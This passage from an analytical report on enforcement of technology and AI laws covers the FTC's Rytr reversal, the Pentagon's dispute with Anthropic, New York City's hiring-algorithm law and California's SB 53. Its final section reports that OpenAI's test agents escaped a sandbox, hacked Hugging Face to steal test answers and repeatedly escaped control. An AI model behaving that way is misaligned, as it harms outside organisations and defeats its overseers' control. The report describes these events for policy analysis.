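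The one-third figure is hard to interpret without the same figure for companies whose cases continued. If a third of those companies also had ties, then the ties made no visible difference. Large companies attract more investigations and also donate to most inaugurations, so some overlap between investigated companies and donors is inevitable. The tracker relies on court papers, company filings and news reports, so it misses undisclosed investigations. Claypool also cautions that an investigation does not prove a company broke the law, or that another administration would have brought a case.

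Policy changes explain many of the cancellations. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which the administration tried to shrink drastically, accounts for 45 of the 159 actions, and 22 of the 159 concerned cryptocurrency, an industry that Trump had promised to support. Amazon escaped a case over its treatment of pregnant workers after Trump ordered agencies to stop relying on disparate impact, the theory that a neutral rule can discriminate through its effects. Decisions like these spare companies with and without ties, so they look more like under-enforcement than selective leniency. But an industry can also buy a policy change, and cryptocurrency companies spent heavily on the 2024 election.

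Claypool's estimate that companies avoided $3.1 billion in penalties is also shaky. About 58% of it comes from Ripple, a cryptocurrency company that gave $4.9 million to Donald Trump's inauguration. The Securities and Exchange Commission had sought $1.95 billion from Ripple, but a federal judge set the penalty at $125 million in August 2024, while Joe Biden was still president, and Ripple paid that amount. The Trump administration later tried to let Ripple pay even less, and the judge refused.

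Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Donald Trump's 2025 inauguration. The donations may have helped in smaller matters, but they did not give either company general immunity from federal enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, took Meta to trial over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and lost in November 2025. The FTC also obtained $2.5 billion from Amazon over misleading Prime subscriptions.

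The most suspicious cases are those with some evidence of motive. Trump fired a federal prosecutor who had charged two donors, the restaurant company Fat Brands and its former chief executive. The prosecution was part of the reason, according to news reports that Claypool cites. The Justice Department then dropped the charges. It also settled a lawsuit against Hewlett Packard Enterprise's purchase of a rival, Juniper Networks, after the buyer hired lobbyists close to the administration. Roger Alford, a senior antitrust official whom the department dismissed soon afterwards, publicly accused the lobbyists of corrupting the process. The department maintained that it had settled on the merits. An insider's accusation is much better evidence than a donation because it concerns the decision itself, although a dismissed official may have a grievance.

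### Rytr and the FTC's other AI cases

The clearest reversal of an AI case involved Rytr, a very small company that sold an AI writing assistant. One of the assistant's functions generated customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that a user could type a few words and receive a detailed review containing claims unrelated to those words. Some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews.

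The FTC alleged that Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive shoppers, which can be illegal even if the supplier deceives nobody directly. It also alleged that the service was unfair, meaning that it was likely to cause substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits did not outweigh. Rytr settled without paying anything and agreed to stop selling review-generating services. The vote was 3–2, with both Republican commissioners dissenting. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, argued that the commission should not treat a general tool as illegal just because somebody might use it for fraud.

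Trump made Ferguson chairman of the FTC in January 2025. That July, the administration used its AI Action Plan to direct the agency to review earlier orders that might unduly burden AI innovation, and in December the commission voted 2–0 to set aside the Rytr order. It now held that the original complaint had not shown a violation, reasoning that a user might want a draft review to edit into something true and that the complaint had not identified any shopper misled by a Rytr review.

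Critics respond that Rytr offered a function specifically for reviews, rather than a general tool, and that it invented experiences the user had never described. They add that nobody needs tens of thousands of honest reviews. The order also left the rest of Rytr's business alone. The critics seem to have the better argument about the review function, because the details that made the reviews persuasive were also the most likely to be false. The FTC's stronger objection was that a complaint about harm to shoppers should have included some evidence that shoppers were harmed.

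The commission did not abandon AI cases in general.

| Company or subject | Allegation or concern | What the FTC did in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | Advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing it against a human one | Finalised a 2024 settlement of $193,000 |
| Workado | Claimed its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate, when a test found 53% | Opened and settled a new case |
| Air AI | Made false promises of earnings to small businesses | Sued |
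| Companion chatbots | Possible harm to children | Demanded information from seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI |
| Rytr | Supplied a tool for fake reviews | Set the order aside |

The FTC kept pursuing companies that lied about their own AI products but dropped its case against Rytr, whose customers might use its product to deceive others. Ferguson had stated this principle before he had the power to act on it, and the FTC applied it consistently. Because Rytr also had no known ties to Trump, the case is a poor example of selective leniency, although dropping it narrows the law for every developer whose product helps other people deceive. Enforcement would become selective if the FTC revived the broader theory against a company the administration disliked.

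### Presidential control of the FTC

Congress designed the FTC to resist that kind of pressure. Since 1914 the law had allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired both Democratic commissioners. One of them, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, was told only that her service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities (Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026)). She sued, and a lower court found the firing unlawful.

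The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three on 29 June 2026. It held that the limits on removing FTC commissioners violate the Constitution, and it overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld them (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). According to the National Law Review, the only part of the old decision that survives is the observation that an agency exercising "no part of the executive power" need not be subject to presidential removal. An agency that investigates and sues companies is unlikely to fit that description. The Court did not, however, let Trump fire a Federal Reserve governor (National Constitution Center, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

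Supporters of the ruling argue that voters can hold a president responsible for enforcement only if the president controls it. This argument has some merit, and the old protections did not keep politics out of enforcement. Gulen and Myers's draft cites two studies from the early 1980s that found uneven enforcement by the FTC when its commissioners still had legal protection. Congress can also use an agency's budget to put pressure on it, whoever appoints its head.

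The ruling still makes favours easier to grant. A commissioner who wants to sue a president's friend now risks dismissal, and the president need not give a reason that a court could examine. The ruling also lets a president remove every commissioner from the other party, and those commissioners are the most likely to publish dissents. Published dissents, such as Ferguson's over Rytr, can alert the public to a weak case or a suspicious settlement.

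### A task force to challenge state laws

States can still enforce their own AI laws, but the federal government is trying to limit those too. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force, which it did the following month. The task force's job is to sue states over AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy of light regulation. It can argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce, is overridden by federal law or is otherwise unlawful. The order singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. It also directed the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that have them.

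If the task force wins a lawsuit, no state official can enforce the challenged law against anyone. The task force does not decide which companies to pursue, but developers with good access to the White House do not need a favour in an individual case if the government can remove the law for the whole industry.

The task force could be selective in which states it sues, since Republican-led states such as Texas and Utah have AI laws too. State laws differ a good deal in scope, so suing mainly Democratic-led states would not by itself prove bias. A fair test would compare how the task force treats similar duties in states run by each party, such as requirements that a company disclose that a customer is talking to a machine.

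### Claims of weaponised enforcement

Before 2025, complaints about political enforcement came mostly from Republicans and some technology executives. Trump described his own prosecutions as "weaponization" of the law, and according to Public Citizen (2025), executives eager to win his favour began to describe cases against their companies the same way. Public Citizen is hostile to the claim, and some of the executives plainly had an interest in making it, but it still deserves a proper test.

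The FTC's treatment of Twitter is one of the better examples. In May 2022 Twitter paid $150 million for misusing customers' phone numbers and accepted an order on data security. Elon Musk bought the company in October. Over the next few months the FTC made more than 350 demands for information, according to a 2023 report by Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee. The FTC asked for internal communications about Musk and for the names of journalists to whom he had given access to company files.

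The FTC had good reasons to investigate. Twitter was under a legal order to protect users' data, and it had just dismissed about half its staff, lost its senior security and privacy officials and let outsiders look through internal records. In November 2023, a federal magistrate judge refused to end the order or excuse Musk from testifying. The demand for journalists' names is harder to defend, since the FTC could have asked what data outsiders had seen without asking who they were. No other company under such an order had changed so quickly, so there is no similar case to compare. The evidence supports a justified investigation with at least one excessive demand, and it falls well short of showing a vendetta.

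In 2025 the FTC, under chairman Andrew Ferguson, demanded documents from Media Matters, a liberal group whose reports had led advertisers to leave Elon Musk's platform, X. In August a federal judge blocked the demand, finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's journalism.

The claim of weaponisation is weakest for cryptocurrency, where the administration has dropped many cases. According to Gizmodo, Claypool told reporters that many of them began during Trump's first term. Cases that Trump's own appointees opened are unlikely to have started as Democratic attacks on his supporters.

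### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is much better documented. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the facts, most of which neither side disputes. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret security clearance while those terms applied, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

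In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously and that the law did not yet account for what AI surveillance could do. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would either declare the company a "supply chain risk" or use emergency powers to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February.

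The next day Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The four-page memorandum justifying the designation is dated 2 March, three days after he announced it.

The first statute that Hegseth used defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Congress wrote the law in 2010 out of concern about a globalised technology industry. The law lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Judge Rita Lin found nothing in it that allowed Hegseth to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

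On 27 August, Lin also ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. A company claiming retaliation has to show that its speech was protected, that the government's action would deter an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the action. The government can then defend itself by proving that it would have taken the same action without the speech.

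The government argued that it had acted because Anthropic refused its terms, and would have acted even if the company had stayed silent. Lin was not persuaded. The restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and that claim first appeared after the dispute became public. The memorandum cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, the official who wrote the memorandum emailed Amodei about the contract to say "I think we are very close here". Agencies later discussed using Anthropic's new Mythos model for sensitive work, even though the government had treated the company as a suspected saboteur.

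The Pentagon was reasonably concerned because a military cannot easily depend on a supplier that might withhold permission in the middle of an operation. The official who wrote the memorandum said that Anthropic had at one point expected the Pentagon to call in real time for an exception to its restrictions, and that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The government also feared that the company might alter a future model in advance to reflect its own moral views. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked. But the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque, and it did not answer Anthropic's evidence that the company could not change or switch off a model after delivery.

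Anthropic was less successful in a second case. As Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, Hegseth had made a separate designation under another procurement statute, and challenges to it go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April three judges declined to suspend that designation. They named Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for it (The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026)), and gave more weight to military decisions during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses.

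On 25 September the same judges upheld the second designation by two votes to one (Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had not exceeded any limit in the statute or the Constitution, because weighing the risks of new technology was part of his job. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think Anthropic met the statute's definition of a risk. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation a "spectacular overreach" (Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

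The two courts disagree mainly about whether the Pentagon was reacting to Anthropic's contract position or to the company's public criticism, and about how far a judge should question a defence secretary's account. The contract position is enough to explain why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why a company that makes boilers for the navy should have to stop using it for payroll. That requirement had no obvious security purpose, and together with the public statements it makes retaliation the more convincing explanation, at least for Hegseth's wider ban.

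The case concerned the exclusion of a supplier rather than a penalty for breaching safety law, but it shows what a target needs to prove selective punishment. Anthropic claimed retaliation, which depends on motive, so it did not have to find a comparator as a defendant claiming selective prosecution must. It could show motive because the president and the defence secretary had posted their reasons on social media. Retaliation would be far harder to prove against an official who kept quiet about the motive. Anthropic could also afford a long fight in two courts, whereas many smaller suppliers would have given in.

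### Whether new powers over AI invite abuse

The law article *Law Proofing the Future* argues that legislators should mostly resist writing special laws for new technologies, because early laws rest on bad predictions and give officials powers that they then use with bias or on behalf of established companies. It recommends that judges instead apply old, general rules, such as those on negligence and fraud, as disputes arise.

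The Anthropic dispute supports part of this argument. Congress passed a law aimed at foreign saboteurs, and 16 years later an official used it against an American company that had criticised him. An AI regulator with broad power to block dangerous models could similarly target a developer whose politics it disliked, and judges might defer to it on technical questions as they do on military ones.

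But Hegseth did not need an AI law. Without one, officials still have procurement rules, emergency powers and the FTC's authority over "unfair" practices, which is a very open-ended standard. A detailed statute may give officials less discretion than an old, vague one. Relying on judges and private lawsuits also works badly for risks that have not yet injured anyone.

Heitz, Wang and Wang propose keeping regulators but limiting their discretion by having the law specify which violations lead to enforcement. They also propose funding agencies for longer periods to reduce politicians' influence over them. The first change would make it harder to forgive a favoured company after an investigation, which is the stage where their study found favouritism. The swing-state study suggests that officials might get around this by setting looser limits in permits, so that the company commits no breach.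 For AI, the equivalent would be approving a developer's weak safety plan and then enforcing it as written.

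## New York City's law on hiring algorithms

Since July 2023, New York City has barred employers from screening job applicants with an algorithm unless an independent auditor has recently tested it for bias. Local Law 144 was the first law anywhere to require such audits of commercial software, so the city has had longer to enforce it than most governments have had with their AI laws. Yet the city has done little to enforce it. It received two complaints in two years, and when it checked 32 companies, it found one problem. State auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17. There is no sign that the city was protecting particular companies. It waited for complaints from job seekers, who usually have no way of knowing that an employer has broken the law.

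### What the law requires

The law applies to software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for a job or a promotion. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which includes the implementing rules, gives employers three main duties. They must have an independent auditor test the tool no more than a year before they use it, and they must post a summary of the results on their website. At least ten business days before using the tool, they must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will be used and what it will assess. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the law doesn't require the employer to offer one.

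The auditor compares how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, using a figure called the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the most selected group

In an example from the city's rules, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%). Dividing the rate for Black applicants by the rate for white applicants, the most selected group, gives an impact ratio of 0.84. Under a rule of thumb in federal employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

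Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In another of the city's examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. An employer could publish that result and keep using the tool without breaking this law. But other discrimination laws would still apply, and the published ratio would be useful evidence for anyone suing under them.

The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, although fines for missing notices could add to that. An employer with a 1% chance of paying the maximum faces an expected penalty of about $5,500 a year. In 2023, iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that rejected older applicants.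 An employer with a bad audit might reasonably decide that hiding it is less of a financial risk than publishing it.

### How an employer can fall outside the law

The statute covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined this phrase narrowly. A tool qualifies if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's.

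The law does not cover a software tool whose score counts for 40% of a decision when an interview counts for 45%, as long as the employer never uses the score to overrule anyone. If the employer swaps the two weights, the tool needs an audit. The law also covers an employer that automatically rejects low-scoring CVs before anybody reads them, because that employer relies on the score alone.

Employers decide for themselves whether they are exempt, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision. The law firm Fisher Phillips advises that employers can treat themselves as exempt as long as human managers play the predominant role, which is a fair reading of the rules. But an applicant can't see how much weight a manager gave to a score, and a manager who nearly always follows the software may still describe it as one factor among several.

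### What 155 students found

For *Null Compliance*, researchers recruited 155 Cornell University students to search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices in October and November 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, about as long as a dedicated applicant might. The researchers then checked what the students found and invited the employers to correct any errors.

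| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. Those sampled were mostly firms that hire Cornell graduates, so the result is weak evidence about shops or warehouses. The researchers also drew the sample from a list that included employers already known to have posted audits, which should have raised the count.

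The 95% of employers with no public audit did not necessarily all break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that the law did not cover it. Some may have sent notices by email, which the students could not see because they did not submit applications. Others may have used a covered tool without an audit or commissioned an audit without publishing it, both of which are breaches. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart. The study's name for this problem is "null compliance", meaning that researchers can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

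Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York City, so the law changed some behaviour.

The published results were also suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, have ratios below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer had posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 and removed it before the students began, though it may have stopped using the tool in the city. The researchers could not prove that employers were withholding bad results, but that explanation fits the evidence better than the possibility that most tools on the market are fair.

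Under-enforcement of this law is unusually hard to measure because each breach depends on how a company weighs its criteria internally. Outsiders therefore cannot count the breaches, though an official who can demand documents could.

### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit found the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

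The DCWP had received two complaints in those two years, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). To find out why, the auditors made 12 test calls to 311, the city's general hotline. Operators directed three calls correctly, sent eight to the state labor department, and told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the city's website gave no explicit instructions for complaints about hiring software, and the DCWP had never examined why it received so few.

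The DCWP had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They assessed the quality of each bias audit, its data and methods, whether whoever did it was independent, and whether the employer had posted the results properly. The DCWP had a formal workbook for such reviews and could have asked the city's Office of Technology and Innovation for technical help, but its staff used neither.

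A company can commit more than one violation, so the figure of 17 does not mean that about half the companies broke the law. The auditors described the violations as potential, and the DCWP later declined to investigate all of them, so nobody knows how many would have been upheld at a hearing. Still, the gap between one and 17 is too wide for a few doubtful cases to explain.

How the department chose the 32 companies may matter more than how many it checked. It took them from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers that had published audits, so it was checking employers that had at least tried to comply. An employer that used a covered tool but published no audit would not have been on either list.

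Accounts differ on whether the DCWP could have done more. *Null Compliance* says that enforcement depends on complaints and that the law gives the department no proactive powers of investigation. The Comptroller's auditors concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely attempted it. The auditors have the better argument, at least for the simpler checks, because the statute lets the city's lawyers go to court over any violation without first receiving a complaint, and the department needs no special powers to read an employer's website.

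### Why almost nobody complains

To make a useful complaint, an applicant would have to know that software had scored the application, that the employer had given the score enough weight to bring the tool under the law, and that no valid audit existed. The applicant should learn the first of these from the notice. But if an employer breaks the law by giving no notice, the applicant gets only a rejection or no reply, and lacks the evidence that would prompt a complaint.

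NHTSA receives far more complaints about cars than the city does about hiring algorithms, partly because drivers notice when an engine cuts out. Job applicants may find nothing even if they look. The Cornell students, who had training and knew what to look for, often failed to find a notice after clicking through an average of 17 pages.

The hotline discouraged some complaints but cannot explain most of why so few people complained. If it misdirected real callers as often as it misdirected the auditors, the two complaints received would represent about eight attempts in two years, in a city of more than eight million people. Better instructions for operators would help the few applicants who already suspect a problem.

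In testimony on a City Council bill, the DCWP said it had not received a significant number of complaints about the law and promised to continue an "education-first approach". It later told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This was not very reassuring, because the DCWP relied on complaints to find violations and could easily mistake a lack of complaints for compliance.

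None of this looks like political favouritism. The hotline lost calls before the DCWP could have known which employers they concerned, and the lax reviews covered dozens of companies. No report has linked the department's inaction to a donor or to an instruction from above. Enforcement actions were so rare, and so poorly documented, that there is hardly a punished employer to compare with those the city left alone. If an official had granted a favour, it would not show up in such poor records either.

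Industry influence is more plausible at the earlier stage, when the department wrote its rules. The department revised the definition of a covered tool after hearing from employers, software developers and their lawyers, saying that it wanted "greater focus". A narrow definition spares the whole industry without officials having to overlook violations. Loose discharge permits seem to have spared factories in swing states in the same way. But advocacy groups also commented, and the final version widened another part of the definition, so the drafting history is not good evidence that businesses got the rules they wanted.

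### The city's reply and the record in 2026

The DCWP blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt. It agreed to clarify how to file a complaint, train staff across its divisions and track each complaint from start to finish. It also agreed to consult the city's technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year and make more use of interviews, documents and software demonstrations.

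The department would not research why complaints were so few, set up a process for finding breaches without them, or fully investigate the potential violations that the auditors had identified, though it said it might review some. The main weakness therefore remains, because annual monitoring will mostly catch employers that have already published an audit, which are easy for the department to find. An employer that has published nothing still faces little risk of enforcement, and it now has another reason not to publish a first audit, since doing so would expose it to monitoring.

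Several firms predicted a crackdown anyway. DLA Piper expected more frequent investigations and higher penalties, and an IT company titled a blog post *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. Firms like these sell advice or services to worried employers, so their forecasts deserve less weight. No inspection, penalty or rule change under Local Law 144 appears to have become public by late November 2026.

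But the DCWP has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that his AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. The city also showed in September that it can win large sums for workers, when it obtained $131.5 million from the delivery company DoorDash, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Wins Record $131.5 Million From DoorDash for Delivery Workers* (2026).

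With more staff, the department could look for breaches itself, if it stopped refusing to do so. It would then have to choose among many employers that the city has ignored for years, and the first one it penalised could fairly ask why it had been singled out. If the department had published its criteria for choosing targets beforehand, it could use them to explain its choice.

Local Law 144 does not give rejected applicants a right to sue over a missing audit or notice, though it preserves any rights they have under other laws. Bills in the state legislature would let applicants sue employers and the developers and vendors of hiring tools, and would also cover tools that leave the main role in the decision to a human. Illinois already gives people a right to sue over biometric data. A right to sue would help applicants who already have some evidence, but those who don't know that software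 rejected them would be as unlikely to sue as they are to complain.

*Null Compliance* recommends that the law cover any system that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how much weight the employer says it gives the result, and that employers be required to file their audits in a common repository. The DCWP could then ask a software vendor for a list of its customers in the city and check which had not filed an audit.

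## California, OpenAI and the first frontier AI enforcement cases

New York City's law on hiring algorithms is hard to enforce partly because outsiders cannot see the breaches. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, reduces this problem by requiring the largest frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models, to publish their safety rules and follow them. Anyone can compare a company's rules with its known conduct, but only the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can seek a penalty. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law, and Bonta took no public action. He sued OpenAI in November, after its AI agents attacked another company, but relied on much older laws. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out. Other developers have had similar accidents, so the objection has some merit, but the known facts of OpenAI's case are more serious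 and there is little evidence that Bonta had an improper motive.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but its penalties apply only to developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these developers must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and must follow that framework. A catastrophe means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A developer can change its framework but must publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. It must not mislead the public about whether it is complying.

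Developers also have to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm: injury or death after someone steals or alters a model, injury or death after the developer loses control of one, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. It counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

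The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that can face one. People harmed by a violation cannot sue under the law, but employees can sue if their company punishes them for reporting a danger. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators traded away safety and liability provisions and that industry lobbying weakened the law.

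Publishing the frameworks helps outsiders detect some breaches, but the incident reports are confidential. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymised annual summary, so readers will not be able to tell whether the attorney general treated two companies with similar accidents alike.

### New York and Illinois

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares SB 53 with newer laws in New York and Illinois, which also rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers above the same revenue threshold as SB 53. Developers must report a critical incident within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's financial regulator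 will oversee developers, but the attorney general decides whether to sue for penalties, as in California.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit can uncover a breach that no employee or campaign group has reported, but an official still has to act on it. New York City's experience with bias audits suggests that officials will also need to check the audits' quality.

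A favour from one enforcer helps a firm less when other enforcers can also bring cases. In the earlier invented example on expected penalties, an enforcer opened cases on 20% of an ordinary firm's detected breaches and 5% of a favoured firm's. Suppose three states all learn of a breach and decide independently, and only one of them favours the firm. The chance that at least one state opens a case is 1 − (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.95), or about 39%, compared with about 49% for a firm that no state favours. A favour that cuts the chance by three-quarters in one state therefore cuts it by only about a fifth across all three. Real states are less independent, since they share evidence and each may wait for another to go first.

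### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came in early February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the company's first model to reach the "high" category of cybersecurity risk in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework.

The framework requires special safeguards meant to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

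OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It relied on indirect tests and its own experts' opinion to judge that the model lacked this ability. It also acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report.

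Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the framework was clear and that OpenAI should have followed it or updated it before the release. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked long-range autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led the world rankings for completing tasks independently. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy.

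The criticism of OpenAI's procedure is the more convincing one. If a company can explain what its framework means in the same document that announces a risky model, the duty to follow that framework constrains it very little. SB 53 excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. Still, a judge might hesitate to penalise a company for breaking an ambiguous rule, and nobody had shown that the release caused harm, so a careful official could have decided either way on enforcement.

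Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. No SB 53 case over the release appears to have become public since then. Bonta may have found the evidence weak or given other work priority, or he may still have an inquiry open. Outsiders could not distinguish any of these from a favour to OpenAI. The Midas Project has no right to a decision under SB 53, whereas people who petition federal car safety officials do have one.

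### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, were taking a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it applies to its released models and relied on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to contain the agents. They escaped and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

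Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports the state's account that about 1,200 agents took part in a message board and around 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. The state says the attack lasted roughly two and a half days and involved some 17,600 actions. OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

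On 3 August, Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird and 14 other Republican attorneys general wrote to Altman that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They told the company to preserve 11 categories of documents and protect whistleblowers. They also asked it to stop this kind of hacking test until it could show it had them under control.

Bonta, a Democrat, did not sign the letter. His office announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, as described in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). It sued on 16 November, less than four months after OpenAI's announcement. The suit appears to be the first by a US state over the attack, according to a BBC report cited in Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face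 Attack* (2026).

California makes three main accusations against OpenAI. It says the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed sandbox, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also says OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of these tests. Finally, it says OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation by answering subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

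According to the state, OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents, according to Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026). The known incidents vary widely, so the larger figure is not a count of attacks on outside organisations. In one incident, agents obtained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI, while others involved foreign government databases with sensitive health information.

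### Why California used older laws

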